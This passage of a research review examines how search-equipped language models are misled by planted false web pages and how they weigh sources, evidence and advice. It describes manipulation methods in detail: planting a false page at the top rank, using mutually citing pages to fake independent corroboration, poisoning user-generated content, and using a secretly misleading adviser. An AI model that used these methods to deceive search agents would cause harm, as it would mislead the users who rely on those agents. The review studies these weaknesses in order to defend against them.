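The largest test with a false page ranked first is *Synthetic Web*, by Shah and Ozgur (2026). They had GPT-5 generate four small webs about laws, companies and events that do not exist, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites in total. A model cannot answer questions about these worlds from memory, and the researchers know which claims are true. As a further check, they put each question to GPT-5 four times without a search tool and dropped those it got right at least twice, which left 587 questions.

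Each search returned the title, website and a short extract of ten articles, and a model had to open an article to read the rest. It could continue for up to 100 rounds. Each model answered every question ten times with the results in their normal order, and ten times with a false article on the same topic placed first in the results of the first search.

| Model | Correct without the planted article | Correct with it in first place |
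|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two smallest models got almost nothing right in either condition, so their scores don't measure the planted article's effect. The other four lost between about 65% (o3) and 86% (GPT-4o) of their correct answers.

The models hardly searched more when the planted article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without it and 6.61 with it. The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply. They failed even though the prompt included instructions to be sceptical and compare sources where possible, and a warning that articles might contain fabrications.

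Shah and Ozgur overstate the reliability of their worlds when they describe the planted page as one false article among thousands of truthful ones. They deliberately gave 43% of the websites low credibility, and GPT-5 wrote false claims into the material on each topic. Ordinary searches could therefore return unreliable articles too, which may help explain why GPT-5 missed a third of the questions even without the planted page.

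### The $8.7 million penalty

Shah and Ozgur give a worked example about an invented 2026 law. The question is what the maximum penalty per violation is for deploying an autonomous agent in regulated financial markets without a licence. The correct answer, $2.5 million, appears in at least four articles: a summary that cites the relevant section of the law, a news report that quotes Treasury guidance, a longer policy analysis, and notes on a court case.

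The planted article gives the penalty as $8.7 million. According to the article, an unpublished review proves that the lower figure comes from a draft that lawmakers changed before passing the law. GPT-4o searched once, opened this article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the wrong figure.

A careful reader had reasons to doubt the article. It appeared on a website with low credibility, under a headline about what the Treasury did not want people to know, and no other article mentioned the unpublished review.

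The planted article attributes the others' agreement to an abandoned draft that all four writers copied. If that were true, the four would count as one source, so counting the articles on each side is not quite enough to decide which side is right. The Treasury guidance and the court notes are evidence against that explanation. Officials enforce a law as passed, and the notes refer to $2.5 million as the statutory maximum, so neither is likely to be based on an early draft.

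The example seems easier than many of the questions. Shah and Ozgur write that no single document contains a complete answer, but in this example each of the four truthful articles does. When a model has to combine several articles to find the truth, a false page that gives a complete answer has an advantage unrelated to its rank.

### How well people did

People who used the same search tool got 98% of answers right without the planted article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur present this as a check that the questions are answerable, not as a full comparison of people with models. The check covered only 50 questions from one of the four worlds. One answer per question could not produce a score of exactly 93%, so it is unclear how many answers the score is based on.

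The design may also have helped the participants. Each question came up in both conditions, apparently for the same person, with other questions in between. Someone who had already found the true answer could remember it when the false article appeared. Because the order of the conditions varied, this could have happened on about half of the questions. But even if participants got that whole half right from memory, they must have got 86% of the other half right to reach 93% overall, and 86% is still far above GPT-5's 18.2%.

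### Was it the rank?

Shah and Ozgur always put the planted article first, so GPT-5's drop of 47 points combines the harm from a persuasive false article with any further harm from its rank. Rank hardly mattered if GPT-5 would have scored 20% with the article in tenth place, but it explains nearly all of the drop if GPT-5 would have scored 60%. Shah and Ozgur suggest that models treat rank as a stand-in for strength of evidence, but call this a hypothesis and recommend testing other positions.

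They also describe first place as "a controlled lower bound on vulnerability". This is reasonable if it means the worst case is at least this bad, since someone who planted several articles could do more harm. As a statement about rank, though, first place is probably closer to an upper bound. If position matters, first place is likely to be among the most damaging, so the same article would do less harm in most other places. Dong and colleagues put the planted page last in their own test because always putting it first could overstate the risk.

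When Dong and colleagues varied the position of the misleading page for GPT-4.1-mini, the model was misled most often when the page came first, but the difference was small. The model gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of cases even when the page came last, which left little room for a higher position to increase the rate.

In a later experiment, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked models for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and planted pages that promoted an invented product or service. They varied the position of the planted pages for only one model, Gemini 3 Flash. In another, *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. They ran two such systems with three language models each and planted up to three false documents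 per task. The table shows how often the final text endorsed the false claim.

| Test | Planted pages at the top | In the middle, or spread out | At the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, pages that seem to agree independently | 77.3% | 63.6% | 76.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, pages that cite each other | 69.0% | 64.3% | 65.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues, average of six combinations | 66.2% | 65.5% | 64.5% |

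With about 44 questions at each position, Chen and colleagues could easily have missed a true difference of 10 points. Zhu and colleagues used 100 tasks for each combination, and no combination varied by more than 6 points. Timing mattered much more than rank in their experiments. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of tasks when the documents appeared in the first search, and in 85.5% when the researchers added them to the bottom of the last list before the agent wrote its report. Perhaps this was because no later research could displace them.

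The same researchers gave Gemini Deep Research the documents directly, without any search rank. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of tasks when given one document and 54% when given three.

### When order does matter

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, ran the comparison that the Synthetic Web benchmark lacks and found a large effect. They also used invented worlds, but the first page of results always held the same three documents. One supported the right answer, one a wrong answer and one neither. They changed only the order of the right and wrong documents.

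Putting the wrong document first made the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 percentage points more common in nine of ten models. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell whether the wrong answer became more or less common.

The agents saw nine-word extracts and had three tool calls in total for searching and reading, so they could open at most two documents after one search. When the wrong document ranked first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs, and it never gave the wrong answer in those. In the other 142 runs, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. Much of the effect on Opus 5 may therefore have come from what it chose to read.

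GPT-5.6 Sol read the right document in 193 of 200 such runs but still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. It had probably seen one very short document on each side, with little reason to prefer either. Order may have broken the tie, as it did when models chose between equally good product reviews. Reporting that the sources disagreed would have been more cautious, and several models often declined to choose.

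When Xiao and Yu put the full text of all the relevant documents into the prompt, the documents' order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. This condition also gave the models more evidence, so the difference is not only due to their no longer having to open documents.

These experiments may disagree partly because their agents saw different amounts of text before choosing what to read. Position had a large effect when agents chose from short extracts, but little effect when the search tool supplied the text of most pages, as it did for Chen and colleagues and for Dong and colleagues. Shah and Ozgur's models chose from extracts, so first place probably added to the damage in runs like GPT-4o's, where the model opened one article and stopped. Its role is less clear in the runs where GPT-5 read truthful articles and still repeated the false figure.

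Even a large effect of order doesn't prove that models trust a page because of its rank, since none of these researchers varied what they told the models about the ranking. An agent also may not read the page ranked first. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), researchers put a page with the correct answer at the top of the first results, but agents using Nemotron and Qwen3.5 opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 points for Nemotron, although the gain for Nemotron could be chance. Unaided searches had often missed the correct page altogether, so these gains combine the effect of ranking the page first with the effect of including it at all.

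### The pull of a ready-made answer

A false page can do about as much harm even when it isn't guaranteed the top rank. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes 100 tasks in which an agent must work out the answer from records. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record names the supplier, but two separate sets of records lead to it. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that named a different supplier, and let the search tool rank it. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 96.3% to 26.0%.

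A document that answers the question directly probably ranks well without help, so rank may have contributed. But GPT-5.4 also stopped searching sooner, averaging 4.5 searches per task with the false document present and 7.1 without it. It retrieved a complete set of records in 16 tasks with the false document and 45 without it.

Two further tests suggest that accuracy depended heavily on how much effort it took to find the truth. With the false document present, GPT-5.4 got 12 tasks right in a baseline run. It got 63 right when the researchers replaced one set of records with a truthful document that stated the answer. When they supplied all the records directly, so the model did not have to search, it got 91 right despite the false document. The model could usually resolve the conflict once it had the evidence, but it often accepted the easy answer before collecting that evidence.

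Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, produced a milder version of this failure by planting factual pages that answered a slightly different question. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average across 12 combinations of model and test, and by as much as 17.3. The pages did more harm when they looked more like an answer. They also did more harm when they appeared later, whereas if models trusted the top result most, earlier pages should have done more harm.

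### Is the weakness built in?

Newer models have since replaced all those in Shah and Ozgur's test, so the scores no longer describe the best assistants. The other experiments include later models, and the results vary widely. Chen and colleagues gave 13 models the same 44 questions with six kinds of manipulation, and counted how often the answer recommended the planted product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%. GPT-5.4-mini had also written the planted pages and graded the answers, but its result changed in at most one case when Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a sample of the pages.

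These averages include several kinds of manipulation that almost never worked. The most effective kind, which used pages that cited each other, succeeded in 37.2% of cases on average and in 75% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With Gemini 3 Flash, one planted page succeeded 39% of the time, while three pages that had the same origin but seemed to come from separate publishers succeeded 77% of the time. Repeating a single page made little difference, so the increase came from the appearance of independent corroboration.

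Every model received the same planted pages, so the range from 0% to 31.4% is strong evidence that search results need not mislead a model as often as 31.4% of the time. The rate also depends on how the model searches. In the test by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of cases when it received one fixed set of results, and in 57.4% when it worked as a deep research agent. Across all models and search setups, the rate ranged from 4.6% to 90.5%. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only cases that had already misled Qwen3-8B.

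A model can have a low rate without being good at judging sources. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.36 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues think it relied mostly on what it already knew. That protects a model only on subjects it knows. Asked which add-on to install for OpenClaw, an AI agent program, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented one in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected all ten, but when nobody had planted anything, it also wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight cases out of ten, so some of its resistance on this subject was indiscriminate.

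Resisting one kind of false page may not protect a model from another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was never misled by the promotional pages in Chen and colleagues' main test, but in Xiao and Yu's experiment its error rate was 16.5 points higher when the wrong document came first. A page promoting an unknown brand gives a model grounds for suspicion that are absent from a single sentence naming the wrong person.

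Greater general ability does not reliably protect a model either. Zhu and colleagues tested three language models. In one of the two research systems they used, the model with the highest score on a general intelligence index adopted the false conclusion most often, in 60% of tasks.

Some of the risk comes from using the open web at all. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that research agents repeatedly return to the same pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and may cite text that someone has recently added there. If every page about a subject repeats the same error, even a careful reader will probably repeat it. That doesn't explain the errors of Shah and Ozgur's models, because the truthful articles were still in the index and people using the same search tool usually found them.

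## How models weigh one source against another

An assistant that stopped relying on rank would need another way to choose between pages that disagree, and the obvious one is to consider who published them. To find out how models do this, researchers keep a text the same and change the name attached to it, much as Hovland and Weiss did with students in 1951.

### Invented facts from invented sources

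In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) made up both the facts and the sources so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, then changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to an equally plausible alternative. This gave 7,440 conflicting pairs. The sources were government agencies suited to the subject (a civil registry for a person, for example), newspapers, named individuals and social media users.

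Each of the 13 open-weight models tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, read two tables with the conflicting versions and chose answer A or B. The models received every pair in both orders so that position could not produce the result.

A model may lean towards one answer before it sees any source, perhaps because one date looks more likely. Schuster and colleagues subtract that starting preference:

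source preference = P(A when sources are named) − P(A when no sources are named)

P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A, scaled so that the probabilities of A and B add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "May" a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source, and 0.70 when May comes from a council and March from a social media user. The source preference is then 15 percentage points in favour of the council. The researchers average this over all the pairs.

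Every model preferred a claim with a source to one marked as having none. Government agencies came first overall, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Most models slightly preferred women, older people, people with academic titles, and newspapers from the same place as the subject.

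Models' stated preferences between sources don't reliably predict which source they will favour. The researchers asked each model which of two sources was more credible, using 15 different contrasts. In 139 of the 195 combinations of model and contrast, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's choices but significantly stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people when two sources conflicted, but older people when asked who was more credible.

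Models also rarely declined to choose. When no sources were named, nothing in the tables showed which version was right, so the best answer was that the question could not be answered. When the researchers added that option, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 13%, with or without sources. Some larger models gave it a higher probability, but naming the sources had no consistent effect on them. It raised the probability from 46% to 56% for Qwen2.5-14B and lowered it from 59% to 46% for Qwen2.5-32B.

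### When a second copy outweighs a better source

A reader who trusts a civil registry over a stranger online should not switch to believing the stranger because the stranger posts the same claim twice. Two different strangers who agree might deserve a little more weight than one who repeats a claim. Repetition and agreement often occur together in a model's input, because a claim with more sources usually also takes up more of the text.

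Schuster and colleagues separated the effect of repeated text from the effect of additional sources by setting one government table against a social media claim in three arrangements. In the first, the same user's table appeared twice. In the second, two users each had an identical table. In the third, a single table appeared under both users' names, which added a source without repeating any text. The figures below show how many percentage points each arrangement moved the average source preference.

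| | Claim appears in one table | Claim appears in two tables |
|---|---|---|
| One social media user | Starting point | 30.0 |
| Two social media users | 6.2 | 33.9 |

Repeating the table moved the models' preference about five times as far as adding a second user did. With two users and one table, the models still preferred the government, but repeating the table made all 13 prefer social media. The models therefore gave most weight to the copies, which add no evidence. They even usually preferred a repeated claim with no source to a sourced claim that appeared once.

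The setup with two users and two tables resembles the footbridge search, where two websites copied the content farm's article. An assistant that reacted to those copies as these models did would answer "March", even though the council is in a better position to know.

The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases they did not restore the original order of sources.

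Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrow task, worked better. Schuster and colleagues kept one copy of Gemma-3-4B unchanged as the "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", on conflicts in which one table appeared twice. They trained the student to give the same probabilities as the teacher gave when each table appeared once. A smaller part of the training, with a weight of 20%, had the student match the teacher on conflicts without repetition, to preserve its source preferences. The training conflicts concerned 12 entities and came from newspapers and individuals. The test used the other 361 entities, with government and social media sources that were absent from the training data.

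The researchers combined this training with a prompt telling the model to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government agency and a claim with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The student model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government (21.5 points, down from 29.6). In conflicts between the government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

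The repeated tables were identical, so a program could have deleted the duplicates. Copies on the web usually have new wording and a different site name, and Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the training would carry over to such copies. The student learned to discount repeated text, which is easier than working out whether two accounts have the same origin.

### Real names and credentials

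When publishers are real, a model can draw on what it learned about them in training. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models texts with the same content under different publishers' names. The models took the subject into account when they recommended research papers. They chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health and medicine, but 19% when it was computer vision.

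The models used credentials less sensibly. Some favoured news outlets with fewer followers, while others favoured those with more. Stating an outlet's age in years often had a different effect from stating the year it was founded. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the service was identified by name, but in only 53% when it was identified by its social media handle. A model that cannot connect a publisher with its real account may also be easy to fool with a fake account.

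Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports of 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names while leaving the articles in place noticeably changed the choices. Most of the larger models favoured articles labelled with a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name, and telling them not to favour any outlet did little to stop this.

Academic papers carry even more signs of prestige. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models ten computer science papers for each of 250 questions and asked for the best one. It kept the titles, abstracts and order the same but swapped the author details, journals or conferences, and citation counts between high- and low-prestige papers. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases, ranging from 22.4% for GPT-5.4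 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The 39.2% is a poor measure of how much prestige raises a paper's chance of being recommended. The models ran at their default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different answers. When a recommendation did change, the new paper had the higher prestige score only 40.9% of the time. The results for papers that started with high prestige are more informative. These papers made up 30% of each list and received 52.1% of recommendations with their real details, but 32.5% after the exchange. Chance variation would not be expected to shift recommendations consistently in one direction, so the details must have mattered.

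As in the experiments with invented sources, the models' explanations did not match their choices. An instruction to judge only the abstract reduced changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. Over the same prompts, the share of explanations that mentioned signs of authority fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, so someone who checked only the explanations would overestimate how well the instruction had worked. A milder instruction slightly increased the number of changed recommendations for the three most advanced models taken together.

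Labels can also change which document a model cites without changing how often it answers correctly. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, a Leiden University thesis, Abolghasemi (2026) gave three older models ten documents per question, each labelled as written by a human or a language model. In one test, a language model had written the document that contained the answer. GPT-4 cited this document for 64.6% of questions when the labels were true and 72.2% when they were reversed, which made the document appear to be human work. It answered 74% of questions correctly either way.

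### Do models know which publishers are reliable?

A preference for good sources helps only if the model can recognise them. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked models to rate 7,523 news websites between 0 and 1 from their web addresses alone. The updated study covers nine models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

The models agreed with each other much more than with human experts. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order, was 0.79 between models and 0.50 between models and experts. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from largely shared training data. If so, nine matching ratings may come from the same few descriptions, and asking a second model to confirm the first would add little.

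Larger models more often declined to rate unfamiliar sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Relative to the experts' ratings, seven models also rated left-leaning US outlets more favorably than right-leaning ones.

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) also tests whether models recognise authoritative sources, but it defines authority by prominence. For 10,000 websites, the "correct" score is PageRank, which depends on links from other sites. For about 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, it is the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on each one. The best of five models reached a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank when given only web addresses. Adding text from the pages usually made the models worse at ordering a list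 of sites, but it helped them tell which of two sites with similar scores was higher. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on such pairs rose from 52% to 84%.

Search engines already use links to rank pages, so an assistant that checked a ranking against link-based authority would partly be counting the same evidence twice.

However, favouring prominent sites did improve answers. Yao and colleagues collected 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages from a deliberate mix of prominent and obscure sites. With all ten pages, the five models answered between 51% and 58% correctly, little better than guessing. With only the page whose web address suggested the most authority, they answered between 63% and 77% correctly. With only the page that seemed most relevant, they answered between 38% and 63% correctly.

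This is good evidence that knowing the publisher can give a model information that relevance does not. But the researchers chose subjects in which obscure sites often spread plausible errors. The same filter might drop the council's notice on the footbridge question, since few important websites link to a small council's site.

### Advisers with hidden motives

A well-informed source may still try to mislead. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested how six frontier models handled advice from such a source. The models had to find a safe download among websites that included malicious ones, pick the best genuine offer from online listings, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. The adviser, GPT-5, had the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead. The models were told only that an external adviser was making suggestions.

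The models succeeded about 71% of the time without advice. Helpful advice raised their success rate by 19.9 percentage points, and misleading advice lowered it by 40.6. The results for individual models are rough because there were only 24 tasks, but the average drop is large.

The models often followed misleading advice even though they could tell it from helpful advice when asked to. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave an average value of −0.47 to the actions the misleading adviser recommended and 0.54 to those the helpful one recommended.

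Robinson and colleagues therefore built a system that separates the rating from the decision. The model first identifies the action the adviser recommends. In a separate query, it rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and in another it chooses an action without any advice. If the two actions differ, a program follows the adviser only when its estimate of the adviser's usefulness is higher than the model's usual success rate.

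The estimate of usefulness starts at 0.5. After a first positive rating v, the paper's formulas give:

usefulness = 0.5 + 0.25 × v²

If the model succeeds 70% of the time on its own, the system follows the adviser's first suggestion only when it scores above 0.89. Helpful suggestions scored 0.54 on average, so in tasks with a single decision the system would reject many of them.

The results fit this. The system raised performance by 36.4 points when the advice was misleading and lowered it by 17.2 points when the advice was helpful. With the system in place, the models scored about 4 points lower with a misleading adviser than with none, and 3 points higher with a helpful one. Most of the protection seems to come from ignoring advice, which is sensible for models that do well alone but doesn't help a model that needs the information. Simply warning the models that a suggestion might be manipulative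 raised performance by 18.1 points when the advice was misleading and lowered it by 15.6 points when the advice was helpful.

### What public assistants cite

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested complete assistants with live search, through the web interfaces that ordinary users see. They used 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They asked about each claim in six ways, three as someone checking it and three as someone who believed it. They then looked up the credibility of the cited websites, mainly in Media Bias/Fact Check, and left out sites without a rating.

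| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Sources per answer | Answers citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

GPT-5 cited more than three times as many sources per answer as Perplexity. Each extra source could be a bad one, so even a low rate of non-credible citations can affect many answers. GPT-4o's rate of non-credible citations depended slightly on the user's attitude, at 2.7% for believers and 1.8% for people checking a claim.

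GPT-5 automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those conversations, 85.8% of its citations were to credible sites, compared with 69.8% in the rest. The slower mode may have chosen better sources, or the questions that triggered it may have had better sources available.

The table cannot show how well the models themselves judge sources, because an assistant will cite mostly credible sites if its search engine returns mostly credible sites. Vykopal and colleagues recorded the pages each model cited but not those it read and didn't cite. The claims they used were also relatively easy to check, since fact-checkers had already written about them. About 89% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site.

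They also used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the assistants' statements. The share of factual statements with support ranged from 74% for Qwen Chat to 86% for Perplexity. Qwen Chat seldom cited a non-credible site, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer rested on such sites. It apparently did not identify the source as one that needed caution.

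### Is preferring institutions a form of borrowed trust?

It is reasonable to believe a civil registry over a stranger about a date of birth, because the registry keeps the records. The experiment by Schuster and colleagues cannot show whether the models preferred the registry for that reason or only because they had learned that official names tend to accompany true statements.

Khan and colleagues' models relied on the medical journal for medicine and much less for computer vision, which looks more like judgement. The models' preference for sources with higher circulation or more followers seems to rest on other people's trust. A follower count shows how many people follow an account, but few of them may have checked its claims. A journal's name is better evidence, because reviewers usually examine a paper before the journal accepts it. Giving popular sources extra weight can also count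 the same evidence twice, since search engines already rank popular sites higher.

Schuster and colleagues argue that trusting institutions is generally good but that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Institutions can be influenced by those they are supposed to regulate, and they can drown out people with better first-hand knowledge. A model therefore needs to notice when an institution has an interest in the answer. Robinson and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which models responded well to other parties' incentives in controlled settings but less well in realistic material such as online advertising.

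A researcher could test this more directly with the footbridge example by showing a model two disagreements between the council and a named engineer, one about the month of the closure and one about whether the council had neglected repairs. The council has a strong reason to mislead only about the repairs. A model that judges how reliable a source is on each question should favour the council less on that one, while a model that relies on the council's official name would favour it equally on both.

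## How models weigh the quality of evidence

A model that knows which publisher to trust can still misjudge the evidence a page gives for its claim. Judging that evidence means checking whether the data exist, whether the method suits the question and whether the numbers are possible. Looking for references, precise figures and technical terms is quicker, and these usually accompany good evidence, but anyone writing a page can add them without having any evidence.

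### Real pages that disagree

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) reports an early experiment on how models weigh evidence. GPT-4 wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Another model turned each question into a statement for "yes" and one for "no", and the researchers took the top 20 Google results for each statement. They kept a page only if two models agreed on which answer it supported, then cut it down to the passage that best matched the question. For the tests on Llama 2, this left 2,208 passages on 238 questions, averaging 365 words per passage.

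In each test, a model read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", without web addresses or dates, and had to answer "yes" or "no" using only those two texts. A passage's win rate is the share of its tests in which the model gave that passage's answer. For example, if a passage was paired with six opposing passages, each in both orders, and the model gave its answer in nine of the twelve tests, its win rate would be 75%.

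To find out what caused a high win rate, Wan and colleagues edited the passages that supported "yes" and tested them again. Some edits changed the style, for example by adding scientific references or making the text sound more neutral, technical or confident. Others tied the text more closely to the question by adding keywords or an opening line that identified the question. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

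The relevance edits raised win rates substantially, even the opening line, which adds no information about the answer. The style edits made no difference or lowered the win rate compared with the control. In the unedited passages, similarity to the question also correlated with a higher win rate in four of the five models. The exception was GPT-4, for which the researchers had only 38 passages to compare.

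Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people consider important. The claim about relevance is well supported, but ignoring those features is not always a mistake. The researchers told the editing model to add references without changing the content, so the references brought no new findings and may have been invented. A neutral tone isn't evidence either. One of the relevance edits is also questionable because it added a sentence that stated the answer outright. A reader could reasonably give more weight to a page that draws a clear conclusion than to one that only hints at it.

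Models also had to answer "yes" or "no", even when the pages did not really conflict. For example, when the question was whether coral snakes live in Africa, one page described Old World species, which live there, and the other described snakes in the southern United States. A good answer would have explained that the pages were about different snakes.

### References, statistics and novelty

Later work mostly confirms the finding on relevance. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how pages get into AI answers, rates relevance and position as the two most robust factors. It finds only weak and unstable evidence that an authoritative tone helps.

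The results for statistics and references are more mixed. *MillStone* (2025), a test of how open-minded models are, contrasts Wan and colleagues' results with those of Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that adding statistics and quotations made a page more prominent in AI search. The two studies measured different things, since a page can take up much of an answer without determining its conclusion. *MillStone* also objects that the wording of Wan and colleagues' prompts may have pushed models towards one answer.

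In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, an invented one or none. Invented citations raised the models' error rates on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference.

Invented citations reduced errors on false claims in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, but increased them in three other models. With citations, the first three did worse on true claims and better on false ones, which is consistent with citations making them doubt any claim. Some of that doubt may have been reasonable, because half of the citations came from a different field from the claim. Either way, Wan and colleagues' result for references does not extend to all models and tasks.

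*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared people with eight models in judging whether a reply should change the original poster's mind. Both favored longer replies with evidence. People also favored replies that differed more from the original post (an odds ratio of 1.15), while models favored them less (0.91). These effects are small, but the models' result fits a preference for text that resembles what they have already read. In the footbridge example, a dated photograph could establish the month even if it shared few words with the question.

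Models respond to the substance of arguments and evidence to some extent. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that the quality of legal arguments, and not only their rhetoric, swayed models acting as judges, though the effect was significant in fewer than a third of the set-ups. In medicine, *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave 24 models the same studies that expert reviewers had used. Even the best models missed the reviewers' conclusion in at least 37% of cases, and the models failed to show scepticism about badly designed studies.

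### Impossible statistics in a workplace chat

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice that a number cannot be right. They wrote workplace chat threads in which four sources (a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party) give different estimates of the same quantity, and then asked the model for a single best estimate. The threads cover how many customers a start-up keeps, how much revenue an advertising campaign earns per dollar, and how common a disease is in a county.

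Only the analyst's message changes in style. In one version, the analyst makes a bare claim. In another, the analyst describes a sensible method, with or without plausible statistics. A third describes the same method but includes a statistic that is impossible or nearly so. The last describes an unsuitable method in technical jargon.

The analyst reports 75% customer retention from 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval of roughly 73.3% to 76.7%, more than 50 times as wide. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about eight million accounts.

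The other two flaws take more knowledge to spot. The advertising experiment covers 14 regions, which can be split into two equal groups in 3,432 ways. A test that compares the actual split with all the others cannot give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reports 0.00003. The message doesn't name the test, so a reader has to infer that this limit applies. In the disease thread, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between sewage samples and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley estimate a ceiling of about 0.75 for such noisy data but also cite published correlations up to about 0.87, so 0.97 is better described as implausible than impossible.

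Their Source Preference Index measures how far the model's estimate moves from the other sources towards the analyst:

index = (model's estimate − mean of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's value − mean of the other sources)

In one retention thread, the analyst gives a figure of 49%, and the other sources give 85%, 82% and 80%, a mean of 82.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52% to 55%. The index is 0 if the model's estimate equals the mean of the other sources and 1 if it equals the analyst's figure. For 52%, the index is (52 − 82.3) ÷ (49 − 82.3), or 0.91, and for 55% it is 0.82. The threads are invented and have no true answer, so the index measures how much the model relied on the analyst, not how accurate it was.

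Across six models, when the analyst stood alone, describing a sensible method and giving valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 compared with a bare claim. Unsuitable jargon had little effect. But adding impossible statistics to the method raised the index about 74% as much as adding valid ones. For example, if the index were 0.50 with the method alone and 0.60 with valid statistics, it would be about 0.57 with impossible ones. Impossible statistics should have added nothing, and arguably should have counted against the analyst, because someone who reports an impossible interval has made a mistake or made something up.

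Even when the models did not have to give a number, they named the analyst as the most credible source in 76% to 100% of cases with the flawed statistics, compared with 7% to 36% with a bare claim.

### Noticing the flaw and using it

Pradhan and Goley tested whether the models could spot the flaws at all by showing them the analyst's message alone and asking for a statistical review. They counted a review as a success only if it named the specific flaw. They also checked how often a model's written reasoning questioned the statistic when it appeared in a thread, except for GPT-5.4, whose reasoning was not available.

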